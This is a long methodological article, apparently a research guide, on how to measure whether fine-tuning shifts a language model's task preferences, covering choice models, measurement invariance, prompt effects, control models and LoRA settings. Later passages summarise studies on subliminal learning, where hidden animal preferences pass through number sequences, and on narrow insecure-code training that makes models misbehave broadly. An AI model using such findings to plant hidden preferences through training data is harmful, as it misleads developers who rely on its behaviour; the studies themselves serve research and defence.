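if P(A over B) ≥ ½ and P(B over C) ≥ ½, then P(A over C) ≥ max[P(A over B), P(B over C)].

If A ranks above B and B ranks above C, the language model should choose A over C at least as consistently as it chooses A over B or B over C. The Bradley–Terry model always meets this condition and usually exceeds the minimum. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, it predicts that A will beat C 84% of the time.

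Suppose a model follows the ordering A, B, C in 60% of its answers and C, A, B in the other 40%. A beats B every time, and A and B each beat C 60% of the time. The condition requires A to beat C every time, so this model falls 40 percentage points short, even though its average choices contain no cycle.

*Boundedly rational expected utility theory* cites a review that found many violations of strong stochastic transitivity in human choices too, but little evidence of systematic cycles.

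A violation does not prove that there are several orderings. Models of this family, including Thurstone's, are guaranteed to satisfy the condition only if the noise is equally large for every option, although Chawla and colleagues say that all of them satisfy it. For example, suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.1, 0.1 and 5. A beats B practically every time, B beats C 58% of the time, and A beats C only 66% of the time. These rates violate the condition because C's appeal varies a lot, even though there is only one ordering of average utilities.

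### Evidence for several orderings

In the study introduced earlier, Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with fifty items each. They gave each model all of each task's 1,225 pairs, in both orders and under four wordings. They then simulated choices from a single ordering, without assuming a particular formula for the noise, and compared the violations with those in the real data.

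The real data nearly always contained more inconsistency than the simulated data. In the moral dilemmas, for example, GPT-OSS 20B usually chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive, and the executive over an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Mixing several wordings or orders could create such patterns, so Chawla and colleagues repeated the test within each wording and order. The excess remained in all 27 combinations of model and task that they report. The average shortfall in P(A over C) was typically 1 to 9 percentage points larger than in the simulations, except for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, where the difference was close to zero.

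Answer labels could explain part of this. The published procedure draws two random letters for each pair and keeps them across all of the pair's wordings and orders. A bias of half a logit towards one letter would shift an even pair to 62:38 under every condition, and the researchers did not test for this separately.

Their second test is less open to that objection. They fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley–Terry orderings and used it to predict choices on held-out pairs. Random letters on one pair don't help predict the choice on the next, so a letter bias shouldn't help the mixture. The mixture matched or beat a single ordering in most cases, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

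The table gives the effective number of orderings, which is 1 when one ordering accounts for all the choices and 2 when two are equally common. An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge properly.

| Model | Moral dilemmas | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.9 | 1.6* | 3.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
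| Gemma 4 31B | 1.0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.4 | 3.5* | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.8* | 1.9 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 3.0* |

One ordering was enough to describe the model in eight of the 28 cases and nearly enough in a ninth, Qwen 3.6 on city populations. Some of the other orderings look more like confusion than competing values. For example, DeepSeek-R1 ranked Denver third of the fifty cities in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one.

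The two tests can give different results. Gemma 4 needed more orderings for the jokes than for the moral dilemmas, but its excess violations were larger on the dilemmas (3.3 points, compared with 1.1 for the jokes). Something other than switching between orderings must cause some of the violations. Unequal spreads are a plausible cause, and Chawla and colleagues did not compare their mixture with a single ordering that allowed unequal spreads.

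A single scale can also fail to describe a model's preferences when the model gives numbers instead of choices. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked six models for judgements such as how much a person would pay for a flight, apartment or hotel. They found that the answers showed large, persistent departures from the best-fitting utility function.

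### Can a mixture explain the choices?

Mixtures have limits of their own. If 90% of a model's answers follow orderings that put A over B, and 80% follow orderings that put B over C, at least 70% must follow orderings that do both, and those all put A over C. In general,

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Rates of 100%, 100% and 50% break this rule, so no mixture can produce them. Rates of 60%, 60% and 40% satisfy it, even though the majority choices form a cycle. Choices made by coin flip always satisfy it. Song and colleagues found that raising the temperature made their models satisfy the rule more often, probably because it pushed every rate towards 50%.

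In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) applied a full version of this test to five models that compared violations of seven moral principles. They tested each model at six levels of severity and in two presentation orders, which gave 60 sets of choices. In 60% of the sets, one ordering predicted the majority choice on every pair, but in only 13% did the model follow an ordering at least 90% of the time on every pair. Only 22% of the sets fitted any mixture of orderings.

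These results look worse for mixtures than those of Chawla and colleagues, but the test is much stricter. A set fails if a single triple breaks the rule, even by one point. For example, rates of 99%, 99% and 97% break it. Wasson and colleagues also tested each presentation order separately, so position bias counted against the models. Reversing the order changed the ranking or the violations in 26 of 30 comparisons.

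When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all twelve sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ordering and a mixture. For three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the individual sets. They call the improved fit an artefact of averaging. Some of the improvement could instead come from cancelling position bias, but they also averaged over severity levels, so it is impossible to tell. Averaging can also create inconsistency, and they give an example of two sets, each consistent with a single ordering, whose average contains a cycle.

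### How one scale can predict well and still miss something

The evidence for one ordering and the evidence against it are compatible. In the example with the orderings (A, B, C) and (C, A, B), a scale that ranks A first, B second and C third correctly predicts the more popular option in every pair. Its accuracy would be 100% and there would be no cycles, but it couldn't reproduce the three choice rates.

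The cycle rate also depends on the options. A list of 500 varied outcomes contains many pairs where the choice is easy to predict, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, and a list of fifty jokes contains fewer. The low cycle rates in *Utility Engineering* also come from its largest models, while the largest model Chawla and colleagues tested had 35 billion parameters.

The exceptions are large enough to matter in a study of small shifts, because an excess of 1 to 9 points is comparable to the five-point change in the invented case. They mostly cancel in the comparison if they stay the same, but fine-tuning could change them.

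### When only the mixture changes

Suppose the model in the invented case follows two orderings. Before fine-tuning it uses each half the time, and afterwards it uses the first one 60% of the time. The table gives the utilities in logits.

| Task | First ordering | Second ordering | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Summarising | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
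| Poetry | −1 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 |

Neither ordering has changed, but the average utility of proofreading has risen by 0.2 logits. The model now chooses proofreading over summarising 54.6% of the time, almost exactly what a true shift of 0.2 would produce. A developer who only wants to know how often the model picks proofreading can treat this case like a true shift, but a prompt that always brought out the first ordering would show no shift.

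This could happen in practice, because one model can have quite different preferences depending on the persona it adopts. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fits separate scales to a model acting as its usual assistant persona and as six others, including a slacker and a mathematician. The personas' preferences differ across topics. Fine-tuning that made a model adopt one persona more often would change the mixture without changing any persona's preferences.

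In the invented case, summarising now beats poetry 54.6% of the time, although neither task involves proofreading. A shift in proofreading alone can't explain that, but poetry could have become less attractive. A single ordering with the new average utilities would predict that proofreading beats poetry 59.9% of the time, while the mixture predicts 57.6%. Detecting that difference would take nearly 4,000 answers to this comparison alone.

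Asking for several choices in one conversation might show the switching more directly, since those answers should all follow the same ordering. But earlier answers can affect later ones. When Song and colleagues showed twelve models a record of their last ten choices, the average number of cycle-free sets fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30.

### What to report when one scale fails

The report should give the held-out error, the cycle rate and the average violation of strong stochastic transitivity for both versions of the model. *Advancing preference testing in humans and animals* similarly recommends publishing an "intransitivity ratio" with any ranking. The researcher can use the bootstrap described earlier to judge whether coherence changed. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) uses a bootstrap with 1,000 resamples for this.

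If a few items cause most of the misfit, as Denver did, the researcher can refit both versions without them and publish the results with and without those items. The researcher should use the pilot data to choose which items to drop. If the misfit is spread across many items, the separate shifts against each rival category are more informative than one value of d.

A mixture model can help explain the change. The researcher fits both versions of the language model together in two ways, once with fixed orderings whose frequencies may change and once with fixed frequencies but a shift in the utility of proofreading. The researcher then compares how well each fit predicts held-out pairs. This needs a lot of data, and in simulations by Chawla and colleagues the method worked poorly when choices were mostly random or there were many similar orderings. It also uses only the total wins for each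 pair, which don't record which answers came from the same ordering. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that no independent evidence has yet confirmed the orderings they inferred.

Other models represent cycles directly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that gives each option several numbers instead of a single score. Such a model may predict choices better, but it doesn't give an option like proofreading one utility that we can compare before and after fine-tuning.

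## Testing whether the scale means the same across prompts and after fine-tuning

A model can order tasks consistently under each prompt, but the ordering can differ between prompts. The same can happen before and after fine-tuning. Researchers can read a change in a utility as a preference shift only if the scale works the same way in both conditions. Psychologists faced this problem when comparing test scores between countries, languages and age groups, and they call this requirement measurement invariance.

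### What measurement invariance requires

The usual definition comes from William Meredith, who published it in 1993. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write it as

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y).

X stands for the answers to a test, ξ for the trait behind them, y for one level of that trait, g for a group of respondents and F for the probability distribution of the answers. In words, two respondents with the same level of the trait must have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever groups they belong to. The groups can still differ in the trait itself, and researchers usually want to find out whether they do.

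Researchers normally test weaker versions of this condition, using a simple equation for each item:

answer = α + λ × trait + noise.

The intercept, α, is the average answer when the trait is zero, and the loading, λ, is how much the average answer changes with each one-unit increase in the trait. The invented figures below show average ratings, from 1 to 5, of the statement "I enjoy proofreading" by respondents who differ in how much they like proofreading.

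| The item in the second group | Liking of 0 | Liking of 1 | Liking of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the first group (α = 3, λ = 0.5) | 3.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Higher intercept (α = 3.4, λ = 0.5) | 3.4 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Higher loading (α = 3, λ = 0.9) | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 |
| No link to liking (α = 3.5, λ = 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Configural invariance requires only that the same items reflect the same traits in both groups, and the bottom row doesn't meet this requirement. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings. The item with the higher intercept meets it because one extra unit of liking still adds half a point, so differences between respondents within each group remain comparable. Group averages aren't comparable, because everyone in the second group scores 0.4 higher for the same liking. Comparing averages requires scalar invariance, which means the intercepts must also be equal.

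A single respondent's ratings can't show which of these has failed. If a rating goes from 3.5 to 3.9, the intercept or the loading may have risen, or the item may be unchanged and the respondent's liking may have grown from 1 to 1.8.

### What happened when models took personality tests

Sühr and colleagues tested the configural level in the 2023 study described earlier. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered a sixty-item personality questionnaire as 100 different personas. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which identifies groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. In human samples, the items form five groups matching the five traits the questionnaire is meant to measure. None of the three models' answers formed the same five groups.

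They also measured how well the five-trait structure fitted each set of answers, on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and 0.95 is the usual minimum. The models scored between 0.24 and 0.58. People scored only 0.71 on a similar questionnaire, and when the researchers fitted each trait separately, GPT-4's average in its better setting (0.78) was practically the same as the human average (0.79). Part of the misfit therefore comes from the questionnaire or from a demanding threshold. A more detailed structure, with an extra term for the habit of agreeing, showed a clearer difference between people and models. It fitted human answers acceptably or nearly so, but the fitting program could not find a solution for any of the models. Since no model passed this stage, the researchers did not compare loadings and intercepts.

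In one example from *Position*, open-mindedness among people has a loading of 0.60 on the item about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things, so it explains 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4 without personas, the loading was 0.25, and the trait explained about 6%. Those runs differed only through random sampling and its effect on later answers, and 18 of the 60 items got the same answer every time, so there was little variation for any trait to explain.

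Sühr and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between models, and that part applies to a test of task preferences, even though such a test doesn't need to reproduce the structure of human personality. MMLU, a widely used knowledge benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Fine-tuning a model on law would raise its overall score, but Sühr and colleagues consider it absurd to call that a gain in general intelligence. Likewise, if most of the proofreading tasks in a test were legal and fine-tuning made only legal proofreading more attractive to the model, the result would look like a new liking for proofreading in general.

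### The same levels in paired choices

A before-and-after study has only two respondents, far too few for factor analysis. But it has many pairs of options, and the three levels apply to those pairs.

| Level | What must stay the same | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure, such as a single ordering | The model follows an ordering under one prompt and chooses at random under another |
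| Metric | Sharpness | Every gap between utilities grows by 30% |
| Scalar | Relative utilities, apart from the common shift | One translation task rises while the others stay put |

The checks in the previous section cover the configural level if the researcher runs them separately for each prompt and each version of the model. A uniform change in sharpness violates metric invariance but is harmless, because the joint equation for both versions estimates it. A change in sharpness is a problem only if it affects some pairs and not others, because a single correction would then be wrong for both groups.

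At the scalar level, the problem is differential item functioning, which means that an item's answers change by more or less than the common shift predicts. Suppose a test has twenty proofreading tasks. After fine-tuning, eighteen gain 0.1 logits and two gain 1.1. The average gain is 0.2, although no task gained 0.2.

### How much prompts change the answers

Failures of this kind between prompts are common and often much larger than 0.2 logits. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell asked five models 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer scale, and in a separate comparison asked for either an answer's number or its full text. With all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 1, people in fifteen countries differed with a standard deviation of 0.114. Changing the format often moved a model's answers by more than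 that.

They also had models judge 600 pairs of cover letters, each pair rewritten from one original to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Changing the number of points on the rating scale significantly affected the ratings for five of the six pairs of values. Asking for reasons before the rating affected three, and telling the model that it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also affected three. In the study's comparison of countries, mentioned earlier, the ranking disappeared when GPT-4o could choose a neutral option, which is a failure at the configural level.

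Forced choices can also shift with the language of the prompt. Won and colleagues wrote their 18 value dilemmas in Korean and repeated the test in English on eight models, with forty answers per dilemma in each language. Choice rates differed between the languages by about 20 percentage points on average, and by 15 to 26 points in individual models. Between two and six of the 18 majority choices reversed in each model. Random sampling would produce an average gap of at most about 9 points, so most of the difference was probably real. The models were also generally more decisive in English. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.66 in Korean and 0.82 in English on the index where 1 means complete consistency, which suggests that sharpness differed along with the preferences.

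A different choice rate in another language may reflect a real difference in the model's preferences rather than a measurement failure, since Meredith's definition allows groups to differ in the trait. But the language of a prompt can also affect how the model arrives at an answer. In a separate comparison with reasoning enabled, Opus reasoned before 78% of its English answers and only 21% of its Korean ones. Repeating the Korean condition eight days later gave nearly the same rate, so the gap was not ordinary variation between sessions.

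Translation can also affect some items more than others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites work by Xie and colleagues in which scores differed by 5% to 20% between translations of the same item. When the difference varies from item to item, a researcher can't correct for it by subtracting the same amount from every score.

In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two personality questionnaires to thirteen small open-weight models. They used five clearly different personas and wrote five equivalent versions each of the persona description, the task instruction, the item and the answer symbols. In most models, changing the instruction or the symbols moved the answers more than paraphrasing the persona or the item did. For many items, switching between equivalent versions explained more of the variation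 in answers than the personas did. That comparison depends on how different the five personas were, and the largest model had only 14 billion parameters. Even so, a study that paraphrases its tasks but keeps one instruction and one set of labels may not be varying the parts of the prompt that affect answers most.

Before treating different answers to two wordings as a failure of invariance, the researcher should check that both wordings pose the same choice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) cites a test of reasoning about beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was placed on a box instead of in it. Lin takes this as a sign that the model relied on superficial cues. It may have, but moving the object also changes what a character in the story can see, so the two versions have different correct answers.

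### Crossing the pairs with the prompts

To separate the effects of the prompt from the effect of fine-tuning, the researcher can test both versions of the model on every pair, using every combination of wording, answer format and language. Five wordings, two formats and two languages make twenty prompts per pair, or forty with both option orders. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia that varied five features of a prompt, each with two versions, and tested all 32 combinations. GPT-4 chose the option in one position up to 92% of the time, and only averaging over all 32 combinations removed the bias. If testing every combination is impractical, a balanced subset will do, as long as each pair appears under every wording and both versions of the model get identical prompts.

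The comparison should use matched pairs of answers. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does this for two prompts. It matches answers by model, language, repeat and questionnaire scale, then subtracts one score from the other and divides by the range of the scale. It reports the average absolute difference and tests whether the average signed difference is zero. Random variation alone makes the average absolute difference greater than zero, so only the signed average can show that one prompt consistently produces higher scores.

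For a preference shift, the quantity to compare across prompts is the change caused by fine-tuning. Adding the wording, w, to the joint equation gives

log-odds of choosing i over j = s × [(u_i − u_j) + (a_w + d + δ_w) × (x_i − x_j)] + b.

As before, u is an option's utility, x is 1 for proofreading and 0 for other tasks, s is sharpness, b is the pull towards option A, and d is the shift, which is zero before fine-tuning. The new term a_w is how much wording w favours proofreading both before and after fine-tuning. The other new term, δ_w, is the shift under wording w minus the average shift d, so it is also zero before fine-tuning. Both new terms average zero across the wordings. If wordings differ in sharpness or position bias, s and b also need a separate value for each wording.

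Even a large a_w does not bias the estimated shift, because it cancels when both versions get the same wordings. The interaction between wording and shift, δ_w, does matter. To test for it, the researcher fits the equation once with every δ_w fixed at zero and once with them free, then checks which of the two predicts held-out choices better. Answer formats and languages can have similar interaction terms.

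A test that finds no significant interaction is weak evidence that there is none. With 400 answers per wording from each version, the estimated shift under one wording has a standard error of about 0.14 logits, even if all the pairs are close to 50:50. The test would usually find no significant difference between true shifts of 0.1 under one wording and 0.3 under another, although one is three times the other. Reporting the estimated shift under each wording with its confidence interval is more informative.

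### Finding the items that move differently

The same approach works for individual tasks. The researcher adds a separate term for one task at a time and flags the task if its term differs significantly from zero, which means the task moved more or less than the common shift predicts. Each task needs to be paired with several others, because if it appears in only one pair, its shift can't be distinguished from a shift in the other task.

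Testing 100 tasks at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false flags even if every task had moved by the same amount. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction, limits the expected proportion of flags that are false.

Flagging a task also requires precise data. With only twenty answers from each version, the standard error of a task's shift is at least 0.63 logits, so the two tasks that gained 1.1 logits in the invented test would probably not be flagged. Using token probabilities helps a great deal because it removes the sampling noise.

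The last step is to refit the equation without the flagged tasks and report how much d changes. In the invented test, d would fall from 0.2 to 0.1, but that does not make 0.1 the correct answer. If the two flagged tasks were both about medical leaflets and the fine-tuning data was medical, the better conclusion would be that fine-tuning greatly raised the preference for one narrow kind of proofreading and slightly raised it for the rest. A reader needs both estimates and the list of flagged tasks to see this. The flagging rule should treat unusually large and unusually small movements alike, since removing only the largest gains would always reduce the estimate.

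### How a circular choice of anchors hides a shift

Deciding whether an item moved requires a fixed zero point, which comes from anchor items assumed not to have moved. One way to choose anchors is to pick the items that look steadiest in the data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, did this for two translated benchmarks, with about a hundred models as the test-takers. For each language, their anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. They then measured how much harder or easier every other question was than in English.

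After this correction, 48% of the tested questions on a mathematics benchmark and 32% on Global MMLU, a multilingual version of MMLU, had shifted significantly. The shifts were larger in Swahili than in almost any other language. Over all tested questions, the average shift was 1.14 logits on the mathematics benchmark and 1.50 on Global MMLU. These questions measure ability, and translation may affect preferences less, but average shifts several times larger than 0.2 logits are a good reason to check translated tasks one by one.

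Choosing anchors by their rankings suited Dhar and colleagues, who wanted the anchors to absorb any change that affected all questions equally. If a language makes every question harder by the same amount, the rankings stay the same and the anchors absorb the change. In a study of preference shifts, however, a shift shared by many items may be the effect the researcher is looking for.

Suppose proofreading makes up 60% of the tasks in a test, and fine-tuning raises the utility of every proofreading task by 0.2 logits and leaves the others unchanged. A program that makes the utilities sum to zero subtracts the average gain of 0.12, so proofreading tasks appear to rise by 0.08 and the others to fall by 0.12. A researcher who picks the tasks that appear to have moved least as anchors would therefore pick proofreading. The measured shift in proofreading would then be zero, and every other task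 would appear to have lost 0.2. If proofreading were only a quarter of the tasks, the other tasks would appear to move less, and the method would measure the shift correctly. The method works only when most of the items did not change, and the researcher can't confirm that from the same data.

Removing the items that move most, refitting, and repeating until nothing moves may delete the proofreading tasks themselves when proofreading is a small category. Picking the steadiest items makes the standard error too small, because some items look steady only by chance.

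Choosing anchors in advance by their content, as described earlier, avoids the circularity. The researcher should also compare each task only with others of its kind, proofreading tasks with proofreading tasks and anchors with anchors. The researcher can check further by choosing a second set of anchors on different grounds. If the two sets produce clearly different shifts, at least one set has moved.

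### Does invariance have to come first?

Researchers disagree about how much of this checking must come before a comparison. *Position* takes the strict view that any valid comparison between populations requires measurement invariance, and that researchers can't assume it holds between models fine-tuned on different data.

Lin requires scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ordered answer categories, before comparing people with models, and considers comparisons between model architectures equally demanding. But Lin treats comparisons between prompts or model versions as a matter of reliability, to be settled by checking how stable the scores are. In a table note, however, Lin says these comparisons may also need invariance before anyone interprets a difference in scores as a difference in the trait.

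The two passages are compatible if the purpose of the comparison determines which one applies. Whether a different wording would give the same score is a question of reliability. A study of preference shifts goes further by interpreting the difference between two versions of a model as a change in preference, so the stricter passage applies.

Some survey researchers object that requiring exact equality is too strict. With thousands of respondents, a statistical test will reject it over differences too small to affect any conclusion, and in a survey of thirty countries some item nearly always works differently in at least one of them. Token probabilities would make this problem worse, because without sampling noise practically every task would show some departure from the common shift. A common compromise, partial invariance, allows a few items to differ and estimates the comparison from the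 rest. Refitting without the flagged tasks applies the same idea, and how much d changes matters more than whether every task passed.

Another option is to compare only rankings instead of scores. Didenko and colleagues tested twenty models on cultural values and found that the order of the models held up across roles, topics, languages and temperatures, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. Similarly, Opus was less decisive than Claude Haiku 4.5 in both Korean and English. Rankings are good enough for comparing models that are far apart, but a shift of five percentage points in one model could leave every ranking unchanged.

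Averaging over formats also makes sense only if they measure roughly the same thing. Didenko and colleagues describe another benchmark, STONIC, whose developers would pool results from different formats only if the formats passed tests of reliability and agreement. The formats failed these tests, and the typical rank correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to situations was only 0.04. An average of two measures so weakly related would be hard to interpret.

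### Splitting the error among items, prompts and answers

Researchers who treat prompts as a matter of reliability can use generalizability theory, a well-developed method for dividing the variation in a set of measurements among its sources, such as items, prompts and repeated answers. They can then calculate how much each source contributes to the error of the average. The prompts don't all have to give the same result, because differences between them are counted as part of the error.

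The table applies it to an invented study of the 0.2-logit shift. The study uses 100 closely matched pairs, five wordings and four answers to each combination of pair and wording, for a total of 2,000 answers from each version of the model.

| Source of variation in the measured shift | Variance | Divided by | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 0.09 | 100 | 0.0009 |
| Wordings | 0.0225 | 5 | 0.0045 |
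| Particular combinations of pair and wording | 0.16 | 500 | 0.0003 |
| Repeated answers | 8 | 2,000 | 0.0040 |

The variance contributions add up to 0.0097, so the standard error is about 0.099 logits. The wordings differ less than the pairs do, but they contribute five times as much variance because there are only five wordings. Doubling the number of answers to every prompt would cut the standard error to 0.088. Spreading the original 2,000 answers over ten wordings would cut it to 0.086.

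Hardy and Kim (2026) used this kind of analysis in *Knowledge without Wisdom* to find out why language models judged teaching badly. Sixteen models rated transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching, under several prompting strategies, and the researchers compared the ratings with how much the pupils later learned. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the error, so a better prompt would have helped little. The researchers could not have learned this from the total error alone.

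The theory's summary statistic, the generalizability coefficient, is the share of the variation in a set of averages that reflects real differences between the things measured. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, calculated it for the number of brands that models recommend when asked the same question repeatedly. With five runs per question, the coefficient was 0.96 across 250 different questions. Across five versions of a single question about gifts, it was 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. These are corrected figures, since the paper's first version included results computed from synthetic data, and the lower one is based on only 150 answers. The contrast still makes sense, because different questions call for very different numbers of brands, while versions of one question should give similar numbers, and noise can easily hide the small differences between them. A small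 preference shift is more like the second case, so a high coefficient from a study of large differences is little evidence that a test can detect it.

Generalizability theory also assumes that the wordings are a random sample of the ones that matter. Researchers usually write the wordings themselves, and a bias shared by every wording will not appear as variation between them. Five wordings are also too few to measure the variation well, because even under ideal conditions the 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate.

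Languages are usually better analyzed separately, because developers care about the languages their users speak. Shifts of +0.6 logits in English and −0.2 in Korean average to +0.2, which is not the change that users of either language would see.

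## Choosing control models and sizing the study

The choice of models and the number of answers to collect depend on the claim being tested. Enough answers from two checkpoints can settle whether those two differ. But a claim like "this training data makes models prefer proofreading" covers every model that the same training could have produced. Supporting it takes control models, which show what fine-tuning does without the ingredient under study, and several training runs, which show how much the outcome varies by chance.

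A statistically significant difference between two checkpoints is weak evidence that the training data caused it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared pairs of models that differed only in their random training seed. If the seed had no systematic effect, about 5% of these pairs would differ significantly at the 5% threshold. The share was higher than that on one benchmark and lower on another.

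### What a control model should share

Fine-tuning on almost anything can move a preference, so comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can be misleading. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examined which features of a text change a model's views on animal welfare by fine-tuning models on 100 passages with a feature or 100 without it. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.66 after training on passages with emotional words and 0.49 after training on passages without them. Both scores were lower than the original model's, which works out at about 0.77. Emotional words therefore seem to weaken concern for animals if the comparison is the original model, but to strengthen it by 0.17 if the comparison is the model trained without them. Subtracting a standard correction for fine-tuning would not have solved this, because most fine-tuned copies of another model, Mistral-7B, scored at or slightly above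 their original.

Fine-tuning a control model may also shift the preference the researcher wants to measure, even if preferences change little on average. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned five open models on number sequences from a teacher with no special preference. The probability of naming a given animal changed by only 0.03 percentage points on average, but how much it varied depended strongly on how likely the model was to name that animal in the first place.

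The best control differs from the treated model only in the factor under study. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies training on narrow harmful data that makes models behave badly in general. Nearly every harmful dataset has a control with the same prompts, subject and format, and only the answers differ. One control model, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code, shifted by 0.275, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. Someone who compared the model trained on insecure code only with the original would attribute the whole change to the insecurity, though part of it may come from training on code of any kind.

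Suppose the fine-tuning data consists of 10,000 conversations in which the assistant sometimes praises careful editing. The choice of control model determines which effects the measured difference includes.

| Compared with | The difference includes |
|---|---|
| The original model | Everything that fine-tuning changed |
| A model fine-tuned on unrelated text | The praise, and the subject, format and style of the conversations |
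| A model fine-tuned on the same user messages, with replies that leave out the praise | The praise, and any other difference between the two sets of replies |

Even the last comparison can go wrong if leaving out the praise makes the replies shorter, so the researcher should match their length too.

Varying the amount of an ingredient in the training data provides further evidence of its effect, because a shift that grows steadily with the amount is hard to attribute to one unlucky training run. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two small models on medical advice and varied the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all. The model trained only on correct advice served as the control.

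The researcher must also choose in advance which checkpoint to test. Yanagisawa and colleagues tracked animal preferences throughout training and found spikes and reversals, so reporting only the most striking checkpoint would exaggerate the effect. They averaged over checkpoints instead. For a model that users will receive, the final checkpoint is the natural choice.

### How a shift can depend on LoRA rank

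Fine-tuning settings can matter as much as the data, and LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a good example. A network stores most of what it has learned in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in them. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and adds the product of two much thinner matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/m) × BA.

If W₀ is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, then B is 4,096 × m and A is m × 4,096. The rank m limits how many independent directions the change can have, and the setting α controls the size of the change. At rank 8, LoRA trains about 65,500 numbers for this matrix instead of 16.8 million.

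*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* tested how LoRA rank affects the transfer of animal preferences through number sequences. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model that preferred a particular animal, and repeated this with six generated datasets. The table shows how often the trained student named that animal. The percentages in the headings are the original model's rates.

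| LoRA rank | Cat (9.5%) | Eagle (4.7%) | Owl (1.3%) | Wolf (8.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 39.0% | 22.8% | 10.9% | 20.8% |
| 32 | 12.3% | 21.1% | 16.1% | 50.4% |
| 128 | 1.4% | 71.9% | 13.5% | 37.1% |
| 512 | 1.8% | 6.5% | 0.9% | 10.3% |

A study at LoRA rank 8 would have found that a preference for cats passes to the student more strongly than one for eagles, and a study at rank 128 would have found the opposite. The transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared under full fine-tuning, so the paper calls it an artefact of LoRA.

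That conclusion has not held up. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that the earlier study used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, although low ranks need larger steps. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the weak results at low ranks disappeared and the effect fell steadily as rank increased. With 25,800 examples, a rank-1 student named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 examples, students strongly acquired the preference at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning. LoRA is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it greatly reduces the data required.

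The correction is also limited because Feng and colleagues reported each rank at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference. A developer would normally choose the rate at which the model best predicts held-out training data. Under that rule, preferences for cats and dolphins still declined as rank increased, but students of teachers that preferred owls or dogs acquired little preference at any rank. The pattern also varies between models. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), the effect declined only slightly with rank, as students built on Qwen3-VL gained 3.87 units of log-probability for the teacher's preferred answer at rank 8 and 3.42 at rank 256.

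Other settings can matter just as much. Feng and colleagues trained a rank-128 student on 10,000 examples, and it named cats in 0% of answers. With a penalty that kept the added weights small, a student trained on the same data named cats in 78%. Yanagisawa and colleagues nearly eliminated the shift with a different penalty, which kept the student's predictions close to the original model's early in training. Both penalties are called regularisation, but one strengthened the effect and the other suppressed it, which would have been hard to predict from the term alone.

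A control model needs the same rank, learning rate, penalties and number of training steps as the treated model, and the same number of distinct examples. Feng and colleagues found that higher-rank students trained for forty passes over 10,000 examples still had a weaker preference than students trained for two passes over 25,800. If a filter removes more text from one dataset than from the other, repeating the remaining examples will not make the two equivalent. van der Weijden and colleagues avoided this problem by generating 30,000 examples per teacher, filtering them, and keeping 10,000 from each.

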